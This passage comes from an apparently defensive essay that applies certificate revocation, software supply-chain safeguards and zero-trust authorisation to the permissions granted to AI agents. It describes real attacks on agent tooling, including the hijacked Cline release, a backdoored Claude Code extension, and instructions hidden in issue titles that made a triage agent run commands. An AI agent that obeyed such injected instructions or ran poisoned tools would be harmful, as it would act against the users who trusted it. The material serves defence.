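The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the download. The browser sends the authority a query about one certificate and receives its current status. If no reply arrives, the browser can either refuse the connection, in which case a fault at the authority makes thousands of working websites unreachable, or continue as if the certificate were good. Most OCSP software continues, according to *Intent to End OCSP Service* by ISRG, the non-profit behind the authority Let's Encrypt. Ma and colleagues found that Chrome and Edge did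 not check ordinary site certificates for revocation.

If a browser accepts a certificate when it gets no OCSP response, the check is useless against an attacker with a stolen key. To exploit the key, the attacker must sit between the visitor and the site, and from there he can also block the OCSP traffic.

One proposed remedy, Must-Staple, marked a certificate so that browsers would refuse it unless the site attached a recent OCSP reply. Few site owners wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they did not control (Helme, *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*). OCSP also revealed to the certificate authority which sites a person was visiting. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's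 certificate authority also planned to end its OCSP service, but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 after customers asked for more time (Google Trust Services, *OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

A harness that checked an online list of withdrawn tools would face the same choice whenever it couldn't reach the list. If it always carried on, anyone able to block the connection could keep a withdrawn tool in use. It could reasonably carry on with actions that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, but refuse to send anything until it had checked the list.

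### Sending the whole list to the browser

Firefox now avoids the live query by using CRLite, which compresses the revocations of all publicly logged certificates into a small file. The browser downloads updates every 12 hours and checks each certificate on the user's own machine. An attacker can't prevent the check by blocking one connection, because the browser already has the list, and the check doesn't reveal to outsiders which site the user is visiting.

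Mozilla reports that CRLite downloads an average of 300 kB a day. Chrome's equivalent, called CRLSets, takes about 600 kB and contains roughly 1% of revocations, which Google selects. Mozilla argues that no such selection is safe, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some of those probably stem from security problems. Firefox began using CRLite for all desktop users in version 137, and Mozilla planned to disable OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142.

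Even a complete revocation list contains only the certificates that somebody has revoked. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, searched for private keys that people had accidentally published on GitHub and in public software images. In September 2025 they found 2,622 leaked keys that belonged to unexpired certificates. Certificate authorities had revoked 80 of these certificates, and had given key compromise as the reason for only three.

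The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to the owners and received 54 answers. They then asked the authorities directly to revoke many of the certificates. Despite this unusually determined campaign, only 484 of the 2,622 certificates counted as revoked by January 2026, while 1,534 counted as expired. The tool that produced these figures checks the expiry date first, so some of the expired certificates may also have been revoked.

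### Letting certificates run out

Expiry works without anyone noticing a theft or sending a message, because the end date is part of the certificate and the browser compares it with the current date. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, called revocation services unreliable and the enforcement of end dates "incredibly reliable" in its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The ballot cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate in three steps. Twenty-five authorities and all four participating browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted for it, and five authorities abstained.

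*Shorter certificates are coming* (Helme) gives the exact dates, and *47-Day TLS Certificates* (Hicks, updated November 2026) confirms that the first step is in force and the later ones are unchanged. Let's Encrypt also offers optional certificates that last only 160 hours, as announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). The default lifetime of Let's Encrypt certificates will fall from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

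The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose a certificate lasts L days, a thief copies its key t days after issue, and revocation fails completely. The thief can use it for the remaining L − t days. If the theft is equally likely at any moment, the average exposure is

(1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

| Certificate | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
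| Issued from 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| Issued from 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| Issued from 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt's six-day option | 160 hours | 80 hours, or about 3 days |

Working revocation shortens the exposure further. If it takes effect immediately in a share r of thefts and never in the others, the average exposure is (1 − r)L/2. For 398-day certificates with revocation that works nine times in ten, that is 19.9 days, slightly less than the 23.5 days for 47-day certificates without revocation. But one victim in ten with a 398-day certificate would still be exposed for 199 days on average, while no victim with a 47-day certificate would be exposed for more than 47 days.

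Thefts may not be spread evenly over a certificate's lifetime. In Ma and colleagues' data on certificates revoked because of a compromised key, about 99% of the compromises came within 90 days of issue, and the median certificate had 398 days left. A single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy accounts for more than 65% of those revocations, so the pattern may not be general. But if a key is stolen on the first day, the exposure lasts for the certificate's whole lifetime, twice the figure in the table.

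The calculation also assumes that each new certificate comes with a new key. Many site owners reuse the old key, so the thief's copy works with the new certificate too. A shorter lifetime does not help these owners until they change the key. Ferry and colleagues traced leaked keys to GitHub, and about a fifth of those that still had a valid certificate had been public for two years or more. No certificate could last that long, so the owners must have renewed with the leaked key.

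The same mistake is possible in agent systems. If a thief copies the token that gives an agent access to the office manager's mailbox, a new permission rule on her own computer does not stop the thief from using it, so the mail service has to replace the token.

### Domains that changed hands

Ma and colleagues also studied certificates that became wrong through ordinary business, which may be harder to notice than the theft of a key. They compared the registration dates of `.com` and `.net` domains with public certificate logs to find certificates issued before a domain's new registration and still valid after it. In data running to July 2021, they found 7.7 million such certificates covering 3.6 million domains. In each case, the previous holder could still present a valid certificate for a name that had probably passed to somebody else.

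An attacker could cheaply obtain a certificate that outlasts his ownership of a domain. He registers the domain, obtains a certificate for the maximum period and returns the domain to the registrar for a refund. Whoever registers it next has no reason to suspect that the certificate exists.

The true number is probably higher, because the method misses domains sold directly from one owner to another, which keep their registration date. The method also does not show how many people abused their old certificates. In a random sample of 100,000 affected domains, about 1% had links to malware or malicious web addresses while the old holder still controlled a certificate.

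Hosting arrangements produced even more of these certificates per day. Cloudflare, which delivers websites from its own network, often obtains and keeps its customers' certificates. In three months of 2022, 695,000 domains left Cloudflare while it still held valid certificates for them. This left Cloudflare with residual authority, like an agent that keeps its permissions after its task has ended.

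Ma and colleagues then recalculated their results assuming shorter certificate lifetimes. For domains that changed hands, a 90-day limit would have cut the total number of days for which previous holders had a valid certificate by 86.7%, and a 45-day limit by 96.7%. The number of affected certificates would have fallen much less, by at most 56% at 90 days. A shorter lifetime mostly reduces how long a certificate stays valid after the domain changes hands, and less often makes it expire before then.

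### How browsers withdrew trust from Entrust

Browser makers sometimes lose confidence in a certificate authority rather than in a single certificate. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, describes a pattern going back more than six years of late and incomplete incident reports, broken commitments and repeated violations of the industry's rules, some of them wilful.

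Removing Entrust outright would have broken every site that used its certificates, so Chrome set a cut-off date. It would reject Entrust certificates first logged after 11 November 2024 and accept older ones until they expired. Site owners could obtain another Entrust certificate just before the deadline, although Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) pointed out that this would only delay the move to another authority. Mozilla chose a cut-off at the end of November, according to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*. In reply to Mozilla (2024), Entrust's Bruce Morton expressed disappointment and said the company would continue its improvement plan.

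SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* explains that a cut-off by date is meant to retire an authority that has fallen short of the standards but is not immediately dangerous. The cut-off gives little protection against a dishonest authority, which could write an earlier date on a new certificate. Chrome's rule is harder to evade because it uses the timestamp from a public log instead of the date the authority writes. Since no certificate could last more than 398 days, the last accepted ones would expire by mid-December 2025.

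A harness could treat a tool's publisher in the same way, refusing new versions while the approved ones continue. Whether it should depends on why the publisher lost the user's trust. In the attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a cut-off before the two malicious releases would have kept the clean version in use. If the publisher is dishonest, its earlier versions are suspect too. If it also runs the server, it can change an already approved program despite the cut-off.

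Google could also leave old certificates alone because each had an end date. The office manager's rule `mcp__mail__compose` has no end date. If her harness blocked new approvals for a discredited publisher but kept existing ones, her rule would stay in force indefinitely.

### What a renewal examines

Certificates show that expiry can limit the damage from a wrong approval, but the certificate authority checks very little when it renews one. It confirms again that the applicant controls the domain. It does not check whether the site is honest, so a fraudster who registers a plausible name can get a valid certificate for it. The check is also automatic, so in most cases nobody reconsiders whether the certificate should be renewed.

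If the mail tool's permission worked like this, it would renew automatically every 47 days as long as the publisher still controlled the server's address. All five of Friday's changes would pass without a prompt, even the sale of the project if the buyer also took over the address.

Automated renewal can prolong an approval that should lapse. Ma and colleagues point out that a person about to sell a domain would probably not request another certificate by hand, but unattended software may renew it shortly before the sale, leaving the seller with a new certificate for a domain he is giving up. Short lifetimes still depend on automation, since few organisations could replace every certificate by hand several times a year.

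Until recently, an authority could renew a certificate without repeating even the basic check, because it could reuse proof of control for up to 398 days. A certificate issued at the end of that period and valid for another 398 days could therefore rest on a check almost 800 days old by the time it expired. The CA/Browser Forum ballot will also reduce the reuse period to 10 days, so the check behind a 47-day certificate will be at most 57 days old. For domains that change hands, this matters as much as the shorter lifetime, because a new certificate based on an old check can be wrong from the start.

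The expiry date of an agent's permission likewise sets only when the permission is re-examined, so the harness also needs something to check. At renewal, it could compare the tool's definition with the approved text and check whether the publisher's key has changed and whether the task that needed the permission still exists. It would need to prompt the manager only if something had changed. How often this is worth doing depends on how much time and effort each check and prompt takes.

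Expiry has some value even if renewal is a formality, because it ends permissions that nobody renews. If a grant lapses after 30 days without use, a tool that the manager tried once in spring can no longer act for her in autumn. She loses almost nothing, since she can approve the tool again if she needs it.

End dates are also easier to enforce on the web than in agent systems. A few browser makers can set a maximum certificate lifetime for every public website, and visitors soon alert an owner who forgets to renew. In agent systems, each harness developer sets its own rules for stored approvals, and a permission that lasts too long causes no visible fault.

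### What revocation must reach in an agent system

Revoking a saved rule should be easier than revoking a certificate. The manager's harness both stores and enforces the rule, so once she deletes the rule, the next look-up won't find it. But by then the agent may have passed its permission on to other programs.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to tell forty customers that their orders will be late. The agent assigns twenty of the messages to a subagent, a second agent that works for the first, and the subagent receives its own access token. The agent writes the other twenty itself and hands them to the mail service for delivery at three o'clock. At noon the manager learns that the orders will arrive on time.

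*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines why the obvious ways of stopping such work are not enough. The table applies that analysis to her case.

| What the manager does | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the saved rule | Further calls that her harness would have allowed under it | Everything the agent has already passed on |
| Cancels the task | The task, if the service acts on the request in time | Work already under way and messages already in the queue |
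| Closes the program | One process on her computer | The subagent, if it runs elsewhere, and the queue |
| Revokes the agent's token | Further use of that token | The subagent's own token and the messages the service has accepted |

Agent protocols offer only weak cancellation by design. In MCP, cancellation is a request that takes effect eventually, and A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other work, guarantees only an attempt. A remote service may already be past the point where it can stop. Removing the mail server from Claude Code would achieve even less, because the service would still accept the token.

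Short-lived tokens do not by themselves stop actions that are already queued. The agent may submit its twenty messages at 11:50 with a token that expires at noon. If the mail service checks the token only when it accepts a message, it will still deliver all twenty at three. The exposure therefore lasts until the last queued action has finished and the last derived token has expired. If the subagent can renew its own token, the exposure has no fixed end.

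Cutting off everything the agent ever interacted with would also be wrong. The subagent may also be working for one of the manager's colleagues under his separate authorisation, so shutting it down would stop his work too. But if she leaves it running, it may finish her messages using his permission.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that starts from the original authorisation, which they call the root. Each root has a numbered period of validity, and every permission derived from it carries that number.

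1. A central ledger closes the current period of her authorisation. From that moment nobody can issue new tokens or subtasks under it.
2. Each service involved installs a fence at the point where it finally carries out an action. The mail service now checks a queued message again just before delivery and refuses it if it depends on the closed period.
3. Each service lists the work it still holds under her authorisation and ends it. Work that has a separate, valid authorisation may continue, but only after the service has explicitly recorded the switch.
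4. Each service sends a signed report, including what it handed to other services and what it received. A coordinator checks that every report has arrived and that the handovers match, so that no message is in transit between two services that both report empty queues.

There are three possible results: the authorisation has no remaining effect, something is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. A missing report leads to the third result, however long the coordinator waits. OCSP software that failed open instead treated a missing response as approval.

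In the tests, a late action still went through in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one run that closed the period without installing fences. The fence stopped the action in the two runs that closed the period and installed fences, as well as after a restart and when an outdated process tried to act. All 17 test runs had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. The tests show that the steps work as designed, but they involved no outside service providers, so they don't show that real mail services, calendars and payment systems would adopt them.

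A service with no fence, no way to query its queue and no reliable expiry can never meet that condition, so the manager would learn only that the outcome is uncertain. With such a service, she could have the harness keep the finished messages and hand over each one only when it is due to be sent. Deleting the rule at noon would then stop all the messages the harness still held. Neither arrangement can recall a message that the mail service has already sent.

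## Approving each new version: the example of the software supply chain

A new version of a program contains code that differs from the code somebody approved, whereas a renewed web certificate repeats the same statement about the same domain with a later end date. If the office manager's mail tool updates automatically, her approval covers code that nobody on her side has seen. If she refuses updates, the tool keeps every flaw that its developers have since fixed, and each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

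Few people could read every release. The Claude Code extension for code editors had reached version 2.1.313 by late October 2026. If the numbering is consecutive, the 2.1 series had more than 300 releases. Software developers faced this problem long before agents, because their programs depend on packages written by strangers, which depend on further packages. They call this network of suppliers the software supply chain and have built several safeguards for it.

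### Lock files and The Update Framework

In JavaScript projects, the lock file is called `package-lock.json` and lists exact package versions and their hashes. The command `npm ci` installs only the listed versions and stops if a downloaded file's hash differs from the listed one. This check detects a package that has been replaced under the same version number.

The lock file does not show that the package was harmless when the developer first installed it. Nor does it help with the next version, because npm simply records the new hash when the developer updates. It also protects only the project it belongs to. npm ignores the lock files of the packages it installs as dependencies, and a command-line tool that a user installs for the whole computer normally has none. (Corelight's pinned server changed its dependencies through a similar gap.)

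A hash cannot show that a version is current either. Suppose version 1.0 of the mail tool has a flaw and version 1.1 fixes it. An attacker who controls a download server can keep offering 1.0, whose hash and signature are genuine. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues showed in *A Look in the Mirror* (2008) that such control is easy to get. They rented a server under an invented identity, and several Linux distributions listed it as an official copy of their download site.

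The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of this research, prevents such attacks with a set of signed files. The program that fetches updates checks these files in order.

1. It downloads a timestamp file, which the repository signs again at short intervals and which soon expires. If an attacker keeps sending an old copy to hide new releases, the program notices that the copy has expired.
2. The timestamp file leads to a snapshot file, which gives the current version number of each package list. The program remembers the numbers it has seen and refuses lower ones, so an attacker cannot take it back to an older list.
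3. The package list gives the size and hash of every file. The program downloads the package and compares it with the list.

The Update Framework (TUF) ensures that users get the repository's current files, but not that those files are harmless. If an attacker uses a publisher's stolen password to upload a malicious package, the repository signs it like any other.

### Signatures and build provenance

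Thefts of this kind are common. Barbero (2025), in *Open VSX security update, October 2025*, reported that developers had accidentally exposed publishing tokens in public repositories, including some for accounts on Open VSX, an open marketplace for editor extensions. On 30 January 2026 an attacker used one developer's stolen credentials to release harmful updates to four extensions there. The extensions had been in use for more than two years and had over 22,000 downloads, according to Hive Pro's *Attackers Hijack Open VSX Extensions to Spread GlassWorm Malware*.

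Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign releases without keeping a long-lived key that could be stolen. For each release, the publisher's build system creates a new key and proves its identity with a token from a service such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to that identity. The build system signs the release and discards the key, and a public log records the signature. Users can later check the log to confirm that the release was signed while the certificate was valid.

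The signature can also cover the package's build provenance, a statement of which source code, build script and build service produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such statements are to forge. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires that service to prevent one build from influencing another.

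A provenance statement connects a package to source code that people can inspect. With a hosted build, a maintainer can't add a file to the release by hand, as Jia Tan did with xz-utils. But a package built from harmful source code is still harmful, even if its statement is accurate. The user's software must also know which repository and build script to expect, and must refuse a package that has no statement. Otherwise an attacker can publish a package by hand and leave the statement out, much as an attacker could block OCSP replies.

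Who signs an update also matters. Koi's *Marketplace takeover* describes a flaw in Open VSX's automated build process that would have let an attacker publish updates to every extension on the site. The marketplace would presumably have signed those updates too, but the attacker could not have produced the original publishers' signatures.

### Waiting before an update

Some package managers, such as `pnpm` with its `minimumReleaseAge` setting, can ignore releases younger than a chosen age. The user relies on someone else to discover a malicious release first. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

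If everybody waited before installing new versions, less malware would be discovered during the wait, but security companies would still find some because they scan new packages as soon as they appear and don't need victims to find malware. An attacker can also write code that stays inactive for longer than the usual wait. The back door in xz-utils was public for about five weeks before it was discovered, so a one-week wait would not have stopped it.

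Waiting also delays security fixes. If a tool has five a year, a seven-day wait leaves its users with a publicly known flaw for up to 35 extra days a year, while a one-day wait adds at most five. The consultancy Thoughtworks therefore recommends a short review window for new packages, with a faster route for urgent, verified security patches. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the evidence of urgency should come from somewhere other than the release itself, such as a public register of vulnerabilities.

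### Reviewing only the difference

None of these safeguards requires anyone to read the code. Cargo-vet, Mozilla's tool for packages in the programming language Rust, does require this, and it has an exact rule for carrying an approval over to a new version. A project's automatic checks can run cargo-vet and fail if the project uses a package version that its reviewers' records do not cover.

cargo-vet calls these records audits. Each one names a criterion, and there are two standard ones. `safe-to-run` means that developers can compile and run the package on their own computers without unwelcome surprises, such as a program that reads unrelated files. `safe-to-deploy` is stricter and means that the package will not add a serious security flaw to software that handles untrusted input.

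A full audit certifies that one version meets the criterion. A difference audit names two versions and certifies that the changes between them preserve it. If C(v) means that version v meets the criterion, the two kinds are

full audit of v: C(v)

difference audit from v to w: if C(v), then C(w)

cargo-vet accepts a version if it can find an unbroken chain from a full audit to that version. Suppose the mail tool uses a library of 6,000 lines, with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

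| Audit | Reviewer | Lines to read | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of 1.0 | Ana | 6,000 | 1.0 is acceptable |
| Difference from 1.0 to 1.1 | Ben | 150 | If 1.0 is acceptable, so is 1.1 |
| Difference from 1.1 to 1.2 | Carla | 80 | If 1.1 is acceptable, so is 1.2 |

After Ana's and Ben's audits, the project can use 1.1. When 1.2 appears, the check fails and the project stays on 1.1 until Carla has read the 80 changed lines. The three reviewers read 6,230 lines in total, compared with roughly 18,000 for three full audits. Comparing 1.2 directly with 1.0 would also have been enough, even if nobody had reviewed 1.1.

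The chain can break in several places:

- **Nobody has audited 1.0.** Ben's and Carla's audits are then conditional on something that nobody has established. A project that adopts cargo-vet usually exempts the packages it already uses, so that the check can pass. A chain that begins with such an exemption rests on an assumption.
- **Ana used the weaker criterion.** If she certified 1.0 only as `safe-to-run`, the chain cannot show that 1.2 is `safe-to-deploy`, however strict Ben and Carla were.
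- **Version 1.2 needs a new package.** Carla's 80 lines may include a call to another library. cargo-vet demands a separate audit for that library, so the check fails until somebody provides one.
- **The harm arrives in two halves.** Version 1.1 might add a function that copies a message to any address, and 1.2 might call it with a stranger's address. Each change can look harmless on its own, so Carla has to read the changed lines in their context.
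- **Ana missed something.** Ben's and Carla's audits can be entirely correct and 1.2 still contain the flaw Ana missed. Once somebody finds it, a reviewer can record a violation for the affected versions, and cargo-vet reports the conflict with the earlier audits.

Mistakes also accumulate along a chain. If a full audit has a chance f of wrongly passing a version, each difference audit has a chance d of wrongly passing a change, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a chain with k difference audits is

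1 − (1 − f)(1 − d)ᵏ

If, for example, f = 2% and d = 0.5%, the chance is about 11% after 20 updates. A new full audit of the current version would bring it back to 2%. A team that relies on difference audits should therefore repeat the full audit from time to time.

The office manager would not have to read any code herself, because projects can import audits from organisations they trust. Mozilla and Google both publish theirs. cargo-vet can also accept every version that a named person publishes, up to an end date no more than a year ahead. This grant is bound to a publisher and has an expiry date, which her own rule for `compose` lacks.

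Among an agent's components, difference review works best on skills and tool descriptions, which are short and readable. It works badly on code that people cannot read. In the January attack on Open VSX, the extension decrypted its harmful code only when it ran. A reviewer could not have told what that code did, although an unexplained encrypted block is itself a good reason to refuse an update. Difference review does not work at all on a new model, because no reviewer can interpret the numerical differences between two sets of weights.

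### When an extension asks for more

Browsers let extensions update automatically and ask the user for approval only when a new version needs more permissions. If an update to a Chrome extension needs a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Firefox keeps the old version running until the user agrees. Most updates need no new permissions, so users see few prompts, and each one concerns specific new permissions.

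However, an update can do serious harm with the permissions already granted. An extension that corrects spelling in web mail must be able to read what the user types, and a new version could send that text to a stranger without needing new permission to read it. In December 2024 an attacker published a malicious version of a Chrome extension from the security company Cyberhaven, and browsers installed it automatically during the roughly 24 hours it was available. The `postmark-mcp` package would have passed the same test, since it already had to send email to work.

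Finer permissions would help. If an extension had to list every internet address it contacts, adding a new one would trigger a prompt. A harness could also treat an extra field in a tool's input format as a request for more permissions, which would catch an update that lets `compose` add hidden recipients. Extensions for VS Code and similar editors have no list of permissions and run with the same rights as the editor.

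### Two malicious releases in 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline's command-line program on npm. According to Cline's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, the only change was an added instruction that made npm also install the agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. The release was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage appears to have been small, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the added instruction did not start it.

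The second attack came on 29 October. Cursor gets its editor extensions from Open VSX and serves them to users from its own cache. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into this cache. They were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to the hosting company Fireworks, which had exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy old records of coding sessions, found passwords and keys in them, and then got into Cursor's internal tools.

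The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access through SSH. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports an analysis by the security firm Phorion, which found that the harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. On most computers the attacker still could not have logged in, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights. But the code left behind scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension, so a check after installation would have been too late.

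Phorion said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX, but Cursor denies this. Cursor's account is more credible here because it places the fault in the company's own systems, not with a supplier. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Microsoft also investigated, confirmed that the attacker had not broken into Anthropic's systems, and found no malicious copy on npm or in its own marketplace.

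The Cline attacker published a new version through the official channel, while the October attacker replaced files between the marketplace's source and its users. The table shows how each safeguard would have worked if users had applied it.

| Safeguard | Cline 2.3.0 | Altered Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Only for users who stayed on a locked older version | Yes, if the hash came from a genuine copy |
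| The Update Framework | No | Yes, unless the attacker also had the signing keys |
| Required provenance | Yes, against a stolen token | Yes |
| One-day wait | Yes | Only if the wait starts anew when the file changes |
| Difference review | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer compares the file that users receive |
| Consent to new permissions | No | No |

The simplest protection against the Cline release would have been to wait a day before installing it. A reviewer who compared it with the previous version would also have seen a single added line that installs an unrelated program.

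Checking provenance is a less certain safeguard. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, advises users to watch for releases that suddenly lack provenance statements. A rule requiring a provenance statement from Cline's official build would have blocked a package published with a stolen token. But Cline switched to publishing with short-lived identity tokens only after the attack, so before then the rule might have blocked genuine releases too.

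Even this rule might have failed if the attacker had published from inside Cline's release process instead of stealing its publishing token. The provenance statement would then have named the right repository and the right build script. The researcher Adnan Khan had discovered that Cline used an agent to sort incoming problem reports, and that instructions hidden in a report's title could make the agent run commands. An attacker could use those commands to plant files in a cache that the release process also used, and so steal the token. The Hacker News concludes that the token was stolen this way. Level 3 of SLSA addresses this weakness by forbidding one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses.

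Checking only the publisher's name would not have helped in the October case. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security. Verifying the publisher's signature before loading the extension, and refusing unsigned copies, would have worked because the attacker could write to Cursor's cache but had no access to Anthropic's systems.

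A package's contents can also change without its version number changing. Cursor's update mentions users who requested "specific cached versions", which suggests that genuine packages with the same numbers existed. If so, an approval recorded for version 2.1.313 would have covered the altered file too. (cargo-vet's audits also refer to version numbers, but they are safe from this attack because Rust's public registry does not let anyone replace a published version, and the project's lock file records its hash.) A waiting period that starts when the version number first appears has the same weakness, because an attacker who replaces a month-old version gets past it immediately.

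Checking downloads against a list of known malicious files would have been less reliable than comparing them with genuine copies. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October named only version 2.1.313 and gave the hashes of two altered packages. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, which Cursor updated the next day, names versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 and gives four hashes, only one of which was in the original notice. A company that had blocked the first two hashes would have let at least three altered packages through. A single genuine hash for each package would have been enough to reject every altered copy, including those that nobody had discovered yet.

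## Continuous authorisation: zero trust and checks at the moment of action

The safeguards for software packages apply when a new version arrives. Between versions, nobody reviews the approval, although the facts behind it can change at any time. For example, a customer may cancel an order, an employee may leave the company, or a virus may infect the laptop that the agent runs on. Continuous authorisation addresses this by checking again, during use, whether access should continue.

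Continuous authorisation systems make decisions at particular moments rather than constantly, and they differ in when they decide and which facts they use. The table shows four common moments, using the office manager's mail tool as an example.

| When the system decides again | In the mail example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Once per session | When the harness signs in to the mail service in the morning | Everything that changes later in the session |
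| On an event | When another service reports a virus on the laptop | Everything that nobody reports |
| At every request | Each time the agent calls `compose` | Changes between the call and the sending of the message |
| At the effect | When the mail service is about to send the message | Facts that the check does not include |

Frequent authorisation checks are not enough. Claude Code already looks up the manager's rule at every call, but it compares only names, so checking more often would not change the result.

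### Usage control

Older models of access control decide whether to allow access before it begins and do not check again. In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published the usage control model, in which the system can also decide during access. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, credits this model with introducing the continuity of authorisation that later proposals for agents build on.

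A decision in this model can depend on authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations are rules about the attributes of the user and of the thing she wants to use. Obligations are tasks somebody has to perform, such as confirming a summary every hour. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. The system can check any of them before or during use, and it ends the use if a check fails partway through.

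Using a permission can also change the attributes. Suppose the agent may send 50 messages a day. Unlike a saved "always allow", this permission has a counter. Each message lowers the remaining number by one, and at zero the permission stops without anyone editing the rule.

Usage control could detect the changed mail tool if the policy included the hash of the tool's definition as an attribute and required it to match the approved hash. The publisher's key and the AI model's version could also be attributes. Park and Sandhu's model describes how to decide once these values are known, but some program still has to obtain them and keep them current, which is difficult when a component's code runs on somebody else's server.

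### Zero-trust architecture

Anyone who signed in to a company network used to be able to reach most of what was on it, and so could an intruder who got past the sign-in. The zero-trust approach does not trust a user or device just because it is on the company's network. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

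Their design separates the decision from its enforcement. If the manager's company used it for the mail service, access would work as follows.

1. The agent's request reaches an enforcement point, for instance a gateway in front of the mail service.
2. The policy engine decides whether to allow access. It applies the company's rules to current data, such as who is asking, from which device, and whether that device has the latest security updates.
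3. The policy administrator carries out the decision. It issues a credential for the session and tells the gateway to open the connection.
4. If the policy engine later reverses its decision, the policy administrator tells the gateway to close the connection.

Everything behind the gateway forms an "implicit trust zone". Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where security staff have screened everyone and do not screen them again at each shop. The enforcement point cannot apply further rules to anything that has passed it, so it should be as close as possible to what it protects.

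Zero trust can allow several requests under one access decision, although people often take it to mean a new decision for every request. Rose and colleagues include "per-request access decisions" in their definition, but under one of their principles the system grants access per session and may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". The organisation's own policy sets when to decide again during a session, for example when time has passed, when the requester asks for a new resource or modifies one, or when the system detects suspicious activity. Rose and colleagues expect organisations to weigh security against usability and cost when setting this policy.

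A zero-trust system would detect Friday's change to the mail tool, which seems to be a modified resource, only if the company had listed the tool as a resource and could monitor it. Like a harness, the monitoring system could detect a replaced library, as in case (b), only if the MCP server ran on the company's own computers. A gateway between the agent and the MCP server can detect a new description when it arrives, but one between the MCP server and the mailbox receives only mail requests from an authenticated program, just as it did on Monday.

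### One signal, from sender to ended session

A policy engine can reverse a decision only if it is notified of a change, and the service that detects the change first often belongs to another company. In 2025 the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for sign-in standards, completed a common format for reporting such changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines types of event that one service can report to another. The reports are sent over the Shared Signals Framework, which also became final that year. The specifications took more than six years and involved tens of companies, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*

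Suppose a virus infects the manager's laptop at 10:00. Her agent has a session with the mail service, and its token is valid until 11:30.

1. Some months earlier, the mail service subscribed to events from the company that manages the office's laptops. The two agreed on the types of event, the devices concerned and the method of delivery.
2. At 10:04 the device-management service detects the virus. It writes a security event token, a short signed message that gives the type of event, the device and the time.
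3. It sends the message to the mail service over an encrypted connection.
4. The mail service verifies the signature and looks for sessions opened from that laptop.
5. Applying its own policy, it ends the agent's session.
6. At 10:05 the agent calls `compose` and the mail service refuses, although the token has not expired.

The exposure window is five minutes instead of ninety. At step 5, the mail service could also have made the session read-only or required the manager to sign in again, because the profile defines the message but leaves much of the response to the receiver.

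The framework lets the two services test the stream, because a lack of messages could mean either that there is nothing to report or that the connection has broken. The signals also depend on web certificates. OpenID Foundation's *caep-interop* (2026) requires a receiver to check the sender's certificate, including whether an authority has revoked it, before using the sender's interface.

The standard event types concern sessions, credentials, devices and risk levels, and none covers a rewritten tool description. Two services could agree on their own event type, but the operator behind a rug pull would not send the event. An independent sender, such as Koi in the `postmark-mcp` case, would be more useful. A harness subscribed to such a sender could have received a signed warning and stopped the installed copy within minutes.

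In an OpenID Foundation press release, Tulshibagwale says the specifications make zero trust "practically achievable at global scale". He led their development and is chief technology officer of a company that sells such systems, so he has an interest in promoting them. For agents, his claim also depends on the organisations at both ends being willing to cooperate. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the same foundation, South (2025) finds that existing sign-in standards work well within one organisation but may fall short when an agent works across several or runs unattended for hours.

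### NIST's work on agent identity

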